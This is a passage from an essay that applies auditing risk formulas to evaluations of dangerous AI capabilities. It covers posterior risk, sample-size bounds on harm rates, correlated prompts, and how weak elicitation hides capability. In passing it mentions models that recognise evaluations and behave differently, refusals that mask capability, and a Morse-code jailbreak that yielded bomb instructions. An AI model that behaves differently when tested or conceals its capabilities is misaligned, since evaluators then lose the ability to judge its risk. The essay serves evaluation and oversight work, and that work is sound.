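The upper bound holds because three failures can't happen together more often than the rarest of them happens. The lower bound is the case where they overlap as little as possible, and it is zero unless the failures are so common that all three must sometimes happen together. With the averages of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.50, the chance of all three failures could be anything from 0 to 0.30, a range that includes both 0.075 and 0.162.

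So a small product is not reassuring by itself. Three estimates of 0.30 multiply to less than 0.03, but the combined risk could still be as high as 0.30. To believe the lower number, the developer needs a reason based on how the failures are connected. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) reviews methods for calculating bounds when analysts have only partial information about dependence. Some of these methods use belief functions, an alternative to ordinary probabilities.

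### The risk after a clean result

Even with perfect conditional estimates, the product gives the risk before the test, which is the share of all audits, or all releases, in which all three failures occur. An auditor signing a clean opinion needs to know how likely an error is among only the audits that found nothing.

Leslie's main objection to the American formula was that it never gives this number. If the auditor gets to the end without finding a material error, either there was an error and every check missed it, or there was no error to begin with. The posterior risk is the probability of a missed error divided by the total probability of those two outcomes:

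Posterior risk = (IR × CR × AP × TD) / (IR × CR × AP × TD + 1 − IR)

As before, AP is the risk in the analytical procedures and TD is the risk in the test of details. A study group of the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants recommended this version. Woodhead (1992) describes it in *Audit Risk Modelling* as the Canadian alternative to the multiplicative model that auditors used in the United States and Britain.

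Leslie compared the formulas with control risk fixed at 0.30, AP at 0.40 and TD at 0.25:

| Inherent risk | Product | Posterior risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0015 | 0.0016 |
| 0.25 | 0.0075 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.0150 | 0.0291 |
| 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.0826 |
| 0.90 | 0.0270 | 0.2126 |
| 1.00 | 0.0300 | 1.0000 |

When inherent risk is low, it hardly matters which formula the auditor uses. At an inherent risk of 0.90, however, the product is under 3% and the posterior risk is over 21%. The product can't exceed 0.03 in this example, because that is the chance that all the checks miss an error that exists. The posterior risk can rise to 1, because an auditor who is certain that there is an error and doesn't find one must conclude that the audit missed it.

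This makes the PCAOB's worked example look odd, because the example sets inherent risk at 1.0. If the auditor believed that figure, the risk after a clean audit would be 100%, not 5%. An inherent risk of 1.0 makes no sense as a belief about the accounts, but it is a conservative choice for deciding how much to test, because the formula requires more testing at 1.0 than at any lower value.

The choice of formula also affects how much work the auditor does. Leslie considered an audit with an inherent risk of 0.75 and a target of 3%. The product formula allows a test of details that misses one error in three, whereas the posterior formula allows it to miss only about one in twelve, which requires a sample more than twice as large.

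Kinney agreed that the American formula can understate the risk, but thought Leslie's formula understated it too, because it leaves out false alarms. A false alarm occurs when the auditor's procedures suggest a problem in an account whose net error is zero. Kinney assumed that this happens 5% of the time with analytical procedures and 10% of the time with tests of details. With an inherent risk of 0.25, the share of audits with no error and no alarm falls from 0.75 to 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.641. The posterior risk rises from 0.0099 to 0.0116, because false alarms remove good accounts from the group that passes but leave the bad ones in.

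Kinney was less worried than Leslie about what auditors would do in practice. The gap is small when the prior probability of an error is small. Kinney argued that auditors who strongly expect an error are more likely to estimate how large the errors are, so that the company can correct them, than to run a pass-or-fail test on the accounts.

This is a reasonable defence of auditors, but it is less reassuring for AI. If a threshold stays fixed while each new model is more capable than the last, the prior probability of exceeding it should rise over time. Developers will eventually test models that they expect to be over or close to the threshold. They can then do the equivalent of what Kinney describes and protect the model without waiting for proof, as OpenAI did when it tightened security around Astra before reaching a firm conclusion. But a developer who still relies on a clean result at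 that stage is in the situation shown in the bottom rows of Leslie's table.

### The posterior risk for the water company

To apply this to the water company example, we assume that the evaluators tested the model with its safeguards off, that the test never raises a false alarm, and that the test is equally likely to miss the capability whether or not the safeguards would fail.

Of the 1,000 releases, 700 don't have the capability, and all of these get a clean result. The other 300 have it, and the evaluation misses it in 60. That makes 760 clean results. The safeguards would fail in 30 of the 60 missed cases, so the posterior risk is 30/760:

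Posterior risk = (IR × CR × DR) / (1 − IR + IR × DR) = 0.03 / 0.76 = 0.039

Before the test, there was a 15% chance that the model had the capability and the safeguards would fail. After a clean result, that chance is 3.9%. Multiplying the three risks gives 3%, which is a bit too low, but few decisions would depend on the difference.

Now suppose the developer starts out 90% sure that the model has the capability, and nothing else changes. Then 900 of the 1,000 releases have it. The evaluation misses it in 180 of them, and the safeguards would fail in 90 of those 180. The 100 releases without the capability also pass, so 280 releases get a clean result. The product of the three risks is 0.09, but the posterior risk is 90/280, or 32%. The chance that the model has the capability, whether or not the safeguards would hold, is 180/280, or 64%. A developer who announced after a clean result that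 the model lacked the capability would probably be wrong, even though the evaluation catches the capability four times in five.

In this case, the posterior risk falls to 3% only if the evaluation misses the capability no more than about 0.7% of the time. A developer who aimed for 3% as the product of the three risks would accept a miss rate of 6.7%, almost ten times as high.

Leslie's formula would give a slightly different answer for the original example, 0.03/0.73 or 0.041, because it leaves hazards that the controls stop out of the denominator. Leslie assumed that the auditor would find out from the company's staff whether internal control had caught a material error. Cases where it had would then no longer be among the ones where nobody had found anything. But the safeguards on an unreleased model haven't caught anyone yet. In the 150 releases where the model has the capability and the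 safeguards would hold, the evaluation can still find the capability. The evaluation misses it in 30 of them, and these 30 are among the clean results, so the denominator is 0.76 rather than 0.73.

Kinney suggested counting an error that the controls have caught and corrected as no error. In Leslie's example, this lowers the posterior risk from 0.0099 to 0.0080. The AI equivalent is to test the model with its safeguards on. If safeguards that work always produce a clean result, all 150 of the protected models pass, and the posterior risk is 0.03/0.88, or 0.034. The test is no better, because the same 30 dangerous models pass, but they are now a smaller share of a larger group. Two developers with the same model and the same miss rate could therefore report different risks, 3.9% with the safeguards off and 3.4% with them on.

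The other assumptions matter less here. If the test raised false alarms for 10% of the harmless models, the posterior risk would be 4.3%. If it missed the capability only 5% of the time when the safeguards would hold, the posterior risk would be 4.1%. A common cause can produce a much larger error. In the example with the manuals, multiplying the average risks gives 0.075 and a posterior risk of 8.8%, but the true posterior risk is 17.8%.

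### Testing again after an alarm

These calculations assume that a model that fails the evaluation never ends up among the clean results. Prinsloo describes two papers, from 1983 and 1989, in which Kinney questioned the equivalent assumption in auditing. An auditor who gets a worse result than expected may extend the sample and then accept the accounts if the extra items look fine. Each extension gives a real error another chance to go undetected, so the risk is higher than the formula gives. Aldersley, who disagreed with Kinney about other parts of the argument, accepted that auditors will almost certainly understate the risk if they ignore how earlier results affected the decision to keep testing.

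An AI developer could easily do the same thing. Suppose the evaluation finds the capability, the developer suspects a mistake, and the evaluators run a second test. The developer accepts the second result if it is clean. If each test independently misses the capability 20% of the time, the first misses it in 20% of cases and the second in another 16%, so detection risk is now 36%. The product in the water company example rises from 3% to 5.4%, and the posterior risk rises from 3.9% to 6.7%. The developer can run a second test, but it shouldn't overrule the first unless the detection risk accounts for that rule.

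In 1983, Kinney advised auditors to set a target for each component risk and accept the accounts only if the audit met every target. The equivalent for AI developers would be to decide before testing what they will do if a test raises an alarm, and to count every test they ran, including the ones they came to distrust.

### A model that is nearly over the threshold

All the formulas so far, including Kinney's own, assume that the accounts contain either no error or an error exactly large enough to be material. The AI version similarly assumes that a model either has the capability or doesn't, and that one detection risk applies to every model that has it.

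Leslie showed how much this could matter, using a sample of 115 items and a limit of 3% errors. If 3% of the items in the accounts are wrong, there is about a 3% chance that the sample contains no errors. Suppose the accounts are equally likely to have no errors or to be just over the limit. If the auditor then finds no errors in the sample, the posterior risk is about 2.9%. If the accounts are instead equally likely to be just under or just over the limit, the posterior risk is 49.9%, because a sample with no errors is almost equally likely at error rates of 2.999% and 3.001%.

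Leslie admitted that this case was unrealistic, but more natural assumptions still made a difference. Where the simple posterior formula gave a risk of 0.0099, spreading the probability over a range of error rates raised it to 0.043 when the most likely rates were close to the limit, and to 0.017 when the most likely rate was half the limit. Kinney doubted that a more detailed model would change auditors' sample sizes much, and thought that the roughness of their judgments might matter more.

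Leslie's concern seems more serious for frontier models. Anthropic found it hard to decide whether Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, so the model was probably close to the threshold, on one side or the other. An evaluation would probably catch a model far over the threshold, but it may give almost the same results for a model just under it and a model just over it. A detection risk of 20% could be a weighted average of 5% for models far over the threshold and 80% for models just over it.

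The most likely misses may also be the least harmful, since a model barely over the threshold isn't much more dangerous than one barely under it. The product doesn't reflect this because it counts every miss equally. A developer could partly address this by reporting two detection risks, one for models just over the threshold and one for models far over it.

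## How many clean tests does it take to rule out a hazard?

Clean tests can put a plausible upper limit on how often a hazard occurs, but they can't rule it out completely. About 300 clean results are reasonable evidence that a model produces a harmful output less than once in 100 tries, and about 3,000 that it does so less than once in 1,000. These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble the situations that matter, and evaluations of AI models often violate both assumptions.

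### The zero-failure bound

Suppose every test has the same chance, p, of producing a harmful output, and no result affects any other. One test comes back clean with probability 1 − p, and n tests all come back clean with probability

P(n clean tests) = (1 − p)^n

An evaluator who sees n clean tests can ask how high p could be before such a result became surprising. If "surprising" means a 5% chance, the answer comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n this is close to

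p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the harm rate after 300 clean tests is about 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. The 95% isn't a posterior probability, so it doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%.

Auditors use the same arithmetic to test a company's controls. Suppose a manager is supposed to approve every payment, and the auditor can tolerate missing approvals on up to 5% of them. In an example from a PCAOB standard, the auditor checks 60 items and finds no deviations. The standard allows the auditor to conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. It doesn't show the calculation, but 0.95^60 is about 0.046, so a control that failed 5% of the time would pass this test less than one time in twenty. With two or more deviations, the risk may be unacceptably high. A control that failed 5% of the time would produce two or fewer deviations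 in about 42% of samples.

The number of payments the company made hardly affects how many the auditor needs to test, unless it is very small. This helps AI evaluators, because there is no limit to the number of prompts someone could send to a model. But evaluators usually need a much lower tolerable rate. An auditor can accept some missing approvals because most unapproved payments are still correct, and other tests may catch the ones that aren't. A developer would have a serious problem if its model gave usable help with one in twenty requests to attack a water company. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean tests.

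### What a 520-prompt benchmark can show

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this reasoning to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to get harmful outputs from a model. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited benchmarks for this, has 520 prompts. If a model's true harm rate is one in 1,000, it has a 59.4% chance of producing no harmful outputs on all 520. An evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, and the largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

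The table gives the chance of a completely clean result for different harm rates and numbers of prompts:

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Each of these percentages is a detection risk that includes only sampling risk. The assumed detection risk in the water company example was 20%. To get the risk that low, the evaluators would need about 160 independent prompts if a model with the capability revealed it on one prompt in 100, or about 1,600 if it did so on one prompt in 1,000.

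According to Kaur, AdvBench is large enough to test for harms that occur 1% of the time. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers publish the upper bound on the harm rate instead of just reporting that they saw no harmful outputs. For 520 clean prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174.

AdvBench mostly measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, so it is closer to an auditor's test of controls than to a test of what the model can do. The arithmetic also works for a capability evaluation if p is the chance that the model completes a dangerous task. But then someone has to decide how often a model just over the threshold would succeed, and thresholds like Anthropic's CB-2 don't include that rate.

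### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of getting it from a risky model divided by the chance of getting it from an acceptable one. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio near 1 means the result is almost worthless as evidence, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence of safety.

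Kaur compares a risky model with an acceptable one that produces harm half as often. If their harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, they pass all 520 prompts 59.4% and 77.1% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. After a clean result, someone who thought the two models equally likely would lower the probability of the risky one from 50% to 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability falls to about 7%.

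The strength of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator should approve the release only if the likelihood ratio is 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts for a harm rate of one in 100, 9,204 for one in 1,000 and 92,097 for one in 10,000.

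If a harm is rare enough, the benchmark needed to rule it out is too large to run. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds when the harm rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur thinks people should stop asking for larger benchmarks for harms this rare and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't say that any particular weapons risk is this rare, because the true rates are mostly unknown.

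Distinguishing a model from one that is half as harmful takes many prompts. If the acceptable model never produces the harm, the likelihood ratio is (1 − p)^n, and the evaluator needs about half as many prompts. The boundary then moves from one in 72,000 to about one in 144,000, which doesn't change the conclusion much.

### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

For rare harms, it is better to use a test that separates risky models from acceptable ones more sharply. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a team of experts runs an attack campaign, adapting each prompt to the previous answers. The campaign gets a harmful output from 90% of risky models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it gets none, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.90, or one in nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence, if the harm rates were 0.001 for risky models and 0.0005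 for acceptable ones.

Red-teamers often report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. This doesn't show how strongly a failed attack suggests that a model is acceptable. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones. When it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, so a 50% probability that the model is risky falls only to 40%. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both, its failure would provide no evidence.

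An evaluator therefore needs to know how often the method works on each kind of model. For risky models, Kaur recommends measuring this rate with a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. Developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability. A positive control can mislead if the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves differently. The rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate, because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable.

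Experts who send a model 100 prompts in one campaign have run one trial, not 100, because each prompt depends on the earlier answers. To get a second independent trial, they have to start again with a different operator and no shared information. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting each prompt as a separate trial.

### When prompts are related

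Fixed benchmarks have a similar problem. Their authors often write a template and then vary the wording, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others too. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a family of prompts are, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 meaning identical. If each family has m prompts, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

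A benchmark of 2,000 prompts in 50 families of 40, with a correlation of 0.2 within each family, has a divisor of 1 + 39 × 0.2, or 8.8, so its prompts are equivalent to about 227 independent ones. Adding prompts to the same families hardly helps. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that, for repeated ratings, the effective size can't exceed 1/ρ per item, however many ratings there are. The same limit here is five per family, or 250 in total. If the benchmark instead had 1,000 families of two prompts each, its 2,000 prompts would be equivalent to about 1,667 independent ones.

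Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from family to family. For this benchmark it gives an upper bound of about 0.6%, roughly four times the 0.15% that results from treating the prompts as unrelated. Putting the effective sample size of 227 into the rule of three gives 1.3%, about nine times as high as 0.15%. Kaur warns that this is only a rough approximation, because the formula for effective sample size describes the precision of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures.

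Measured correlations vary a lot. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and correlations of around 0.9, so it provides only as much information as about 130 independent questions. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individuals, four models each answered 120 prompts five times. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers provided as much information as 407 independent ones. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) also found dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks. But *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that correlation within prompts added almost nothing to the uncertainty when people chose between chatbots' answers. None of these studies measured dangerous capabilities, so the 0.2 in the example is only a guess.

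Evaluators can't estimate the correlation from a completely clean result because the scores don't vary. The usual correction, which Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends, is to use clustered standard errors. These measure uncertainty from how far each score is from the average and whether related scores differ from it in the same direction. If every score is zero, the standard error is also zero, which wrongly implies certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that standard methods are unreliable for small evaluations more generally. For related questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the families gave accurate intervals at every sample size. An evaluator with a clean result could estimate a correlation by running the same prompts on a positive control, since that model should fail some of them.

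Developers rarely publish enough information for outsiders to make these corrections. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of them were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from AI developers, and none reported how closely the results were related.

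Even 2,000 unrelated prompts might not resemble what attackers will send. The PCAOB tells auditors to give every item in the population a chance of selection, but nobody has a list of future attackers' prompts. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user requests and found that benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The benchmark prompts may be closer to real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check. A mismatch between test prompts and real attacks is a nonsampling risk, which is assumed to be negligible in the auditors' formula and isn't reduced by a larger sample.

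### How often a harm occurs, and whether it can occur at all

Evaluators often use sample size to answer both "How often does the model do this?" and "Can the model do this?", but a result that is reassuring on the first question can be alarming on the second. Suppose a model gives one harmful output in 520 prompts. That is evidence that its harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, since a model with a 1% rate would produce about five. But a single set of working instructions for an attack is enough to show that the model can write them. A test with no harmful outputs can't show that the model is unable to, however many prompts it contained, for the reasons Barnett and Thiergart gave.

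Which question matters more depends partly on the attacker. Someone trying to break into a computer network can usually tell whether an attack has worked, so they can keep asking the model for new attacks until one succeeds. If each attempt independently has a one in 100,000 chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100,000 automated attempts will succeed. Someone who wants to make a toxin may not be able to tell a correct recipe from a wrong one, so a model that is usually wrong is less useful to them.

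The number of users matters too. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that if a prompt produces an unsafe output one time in a million, evaluators who sample ten responses will almost certainly miss it. With enough users, someone will probably see it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests. They estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance, however small, that it produces the harmful output. The few queries with the highest probabilities account for much of the risk. After a mathematical transformation, these probabilities rise along a roughly straight line as the number of queries grows by factors of ten, so the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

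Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method is useful when direct sampling would find nothing, but a factor of ten is a large error in a number that will be multiplied by two other risks. It also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones and that attackers don't adapt.

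*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find evidence that a harmful output is possible. Ordinary sampling can't provide this evidence if every sample is clean, because the true rate of harm could still be zero. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the exact probability of that response. The algorithm steers its search towards harmful responses and adds up the probabilities of the ones it finds. The true probability of harm is at least this total, even if the search misses most harmful responses.

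This gives a guaranteed lower bound for one prompt, provided that the classifier labels harmful responses correctly. If the search finds no harmful response, the lower bound stays at zero. So the method can prove that a harmful response is possible, sometimes when sampling would have missed it, but it can't prove that one is impossible.

### Testing a series of models

Developers test one model after another, so a capability they miss in one may turn up in the next. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this by placing tests on a scale of danger. The sensitivity r(u) is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u. If a model has reached level y and the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests fail to show that it has crossed the threshold is

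P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

This is a continuous version of (1 − p)^n, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. Under this formula, detection risk also falls as a model moves further past the threshold. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the sensitivity is 0.5 throughout. The tests miss a model at level 6 about 61% of the time, but a model at level 10 only about 8% of the time.

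Suppose the evaluators lack good tests above level 6, so sensitivity there drops to 0.1. The chance that they still haven't detected the crossing by level 10 rises from 8% to 41%. Making the tests below level 6 four times as sensitive would lower that chance to about 9%, because the evaluators would probably catch the crossing before reaching the weaker tests.

Bova and colleagues also simulate developers who spend less and less on new tests because of competition. The tests work well at first because of earlier investment, but the models then outgrow them and the chance of detecting a crossing collapses. The developers may still believe that they understand the danger, because their estimates were accurate until recently. These numbers are illustrative, and the researchers admit that the sensitivity of real evaluations is hard to determine.

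*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) adds a budget for the simulated evaluators and sets the capability threshold at completing tasks that take a person about two weeks. In the data Bova used, a task that takes a person twice as long costs roughly twice as much to run on a model. When money is short, the evaluators therefore drop the longest tasks first, though these are the most likely to reveal a new capability.

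The effect of a smaller budget depends on how the evaluators score the results. If they add up the tasks the model completes, giving more weight to harder ones, dropping the hardest tasks lowers the score, so they detect the crossing late or not at all. If they fit a curve relating task length to the chance of success, they can estimate how the model would do on the missing tasks, and the delay disappears. But Bova simulated the results using the same type of curve with a fixed slope, although the slopes in the real data varied quite a lot. Curve fitting might do worse on a model whose abilities don't follow such a smooth curve.

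### Money and time in 2026

The cost of a test varies widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of AI agents, or about $1.84 per run. At that price, 100,000 runs would cost about $184,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford. But one run through GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829 with a frontier model.

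Building realistic tests can cost much more. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described a request for a cybersecurity benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a benchmark of 60, the size of the auditor's sample, would cost $3 million to $6 million.

Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists publicly reported testing periods. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of the same model because the necessary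 experiments would have taken too long. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

However, testing periods haven't shrunk steadily. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* cites a Financial Times report that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with later models. Yet miclchen's list includes six days for OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and about four weeks of access to GPT-5 in 2025. The list was compiled with an AI model's help and covers only disclosed durations, so it can't establish an industry-wide trend.

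Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company during development. It recommends that outside evaluators work within AI companies, with the same access as employees. annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of ten days of safety testing, perhaps rising to 90, before a company can use a new model internally for anything else.

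More time can greatly reduce detection risk if testers use it for independent attempts. Suppose an expert campaign takes two working days and has a 40% chance of finding a capability that the model has. Three working days allow one campaign, which misses the capability 60% of the time. Twenty days allow ten campaigns, and if they are independent, they all miss it only 0.6% of the time. But if all ten campaigns use the same methods and those methods can't bring out the capability, the extra 17 days don't reduce detection risk.

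## How far can weak elicitation hide a capability?

Weak elicitation can hide a capability completely, no matter how many tests the evaluators run. Better elicitation methods have raised models' scores on the same tasks by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points, and an evaluation that finds no dangerous capability doesn't show how much higher the model could have scored.

### Why more trials don't help

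The auditors' formula assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may choose a procedure that can't find an error, as with the unrecorded debts, or may fail to recognise an error in a document they read.

Evaluators can miss a capability by restricting how the model works or by failing to recognise its successes. If they ask a model to plan a network attack in a single reply, they will miss any ability that depends on running code and correcting errors. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the scoring software rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found the fault by reading transcripts of tasks where one set-up had done much worse than another.

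An auditor worried about unrecorded purchases can check the company's later payments, where those purchases should show up. Evaluators can change their method too, but they often don't know which change would reveal a hidden capability.

Suppose there is a probability w that the evaluators' method can't bring out the capability at all. Otherwise, each prompt independently reveals it with probability p. After n prompts, the detection risk is

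DR = w + (1 − w)(1 − p)^n

If w is 20% and p is 1%, the evaluators miss the capability 49% of the time with 100 prompts, 24% with 300, and 20% with 1,000 or even a million. Sample size calculations cover only the second term.

### Where the gap comes from

The elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performed in testing and how it could perform with better prompting, tools or training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is a claim about one testing configuration unless it also describes the elicitation.

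*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists common elicitation techniques, including prompting a model to break a task into steps, giving it a command line or internet access, generating several answers and picking the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computation. Studies had found large effects by 2023, but the software around models has become much more complex since then.

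Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) used results from a public leaderboard to examine how scaffolding affected 18 models. In the most extreme cases, switching to a scaffold designed for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. After accounting for cost and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. But the same scaffold could help one model and hurt another, so an evaluator can't assume that the best scaffold for the last model is the best for the next. The specialised scaffolds may also be overfitted to their benchmarks, which would make them less useful in a real attack.

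A model that refuses a task can look unable to do it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) presents a method for measuring how much capability safeguards conceal, and found that this amount grew with model size in two families of open models. Attackers may find a way around refusals that evaluators didn't try. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release.

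Evaluators can get around refusals by testing a helpful-only version or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning may also bring out skills that prompting doesn't. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can't train a model on examples they don't have. For instance, they could fine-tune it to exploit known kinds of software flaw, but not kinds that no human has discovered.

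### What larger budgets reveal

The best recent measurements concern inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task. Evaluators usually limit it by capping the number of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They raised the caps, let the models summarise earlier work when they ran short of memory, and allowed repeated submissions. The table shows the average gain from raising the cap above the highest budget that evaluators typically use:

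| Benchmark | Typical cap (tokens) | Raised cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

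The two large average gains had spreads about as wide as the gains themselves, at ±11.0 and ±10.4 points, and the FrontierMath result came from only twelve problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their caps were already generous.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they didn't. Network attackers usually find out whether an attempt worked, but toxin makers may not.

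On HealthBench, longer attempts hardly helped. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted a success if any succeeded, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. So a score that has stopped rising with one technique may still rise with another, at least for a user who can recognise the best answer.

The results for cyberattacks are more worrying. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so most attackers could afford one. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The operator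 needed no special skill to get this improvement, and performance was still rising at 100 million tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gap as a difference in time horizon. A model's time horizon here is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the most capable models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. If a developer had set its threshold at 8 hours, the same model would have stayed below it with the smaller budget and exceeded it with the larger one.

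A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. In AISI's data, an hour-long task takes a model millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. A shortage of money had the same effect for Bova's simulated evaluators.

Newer models also gain more from a larger budget. AISI found that the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper with the 50-million cap than with the 2.5-million cap. An evaluator who measured the gap on last year's models and assumed it was the same for this year's would probably underestimate the current gap.

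### From a gap to a detection risk

In this hypothetical example, an evaluation gives scores from 0 to 100. A model's true ability is the score that a capable attacker could get from it, and the model exceeds the capability threshold if its true ability is 50 or more. The elicitation gap follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 8.

A model whose true ability is exactly 50 will score 40 on average. If the developer raises the alarm only at 50, it will miss this model 89% of the time. The developer would miss the model every time if it always scored below its true ability, but a normal distribution with these values gives it an 11% chance of scoring above that level, perhaps through luck.

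The developer can lower the detection risk by setting the alarm below the threshold. The distance between the two is the safety margin, m. For a model exactly at the threshold, the evaluation misses the capability when the gap is larger than the margin:

DR = P(gap > m) = 1 − Φ((m − 10)/8)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To get the risk down to 5%, the margin has to be 10 + 1.645 × 8, or about 23 points. The table shows what different margins do for models at the threshold, above it and below it:

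| Alarm set at | Margin | Misses a model at 50 | Misses a model at 60 | False alarm for a model at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 89% | 50% | 1% |
| 35 | 15 | 27% | 3% | 27% |
| 27 | 23 | 5% | 0.2% | 65% |

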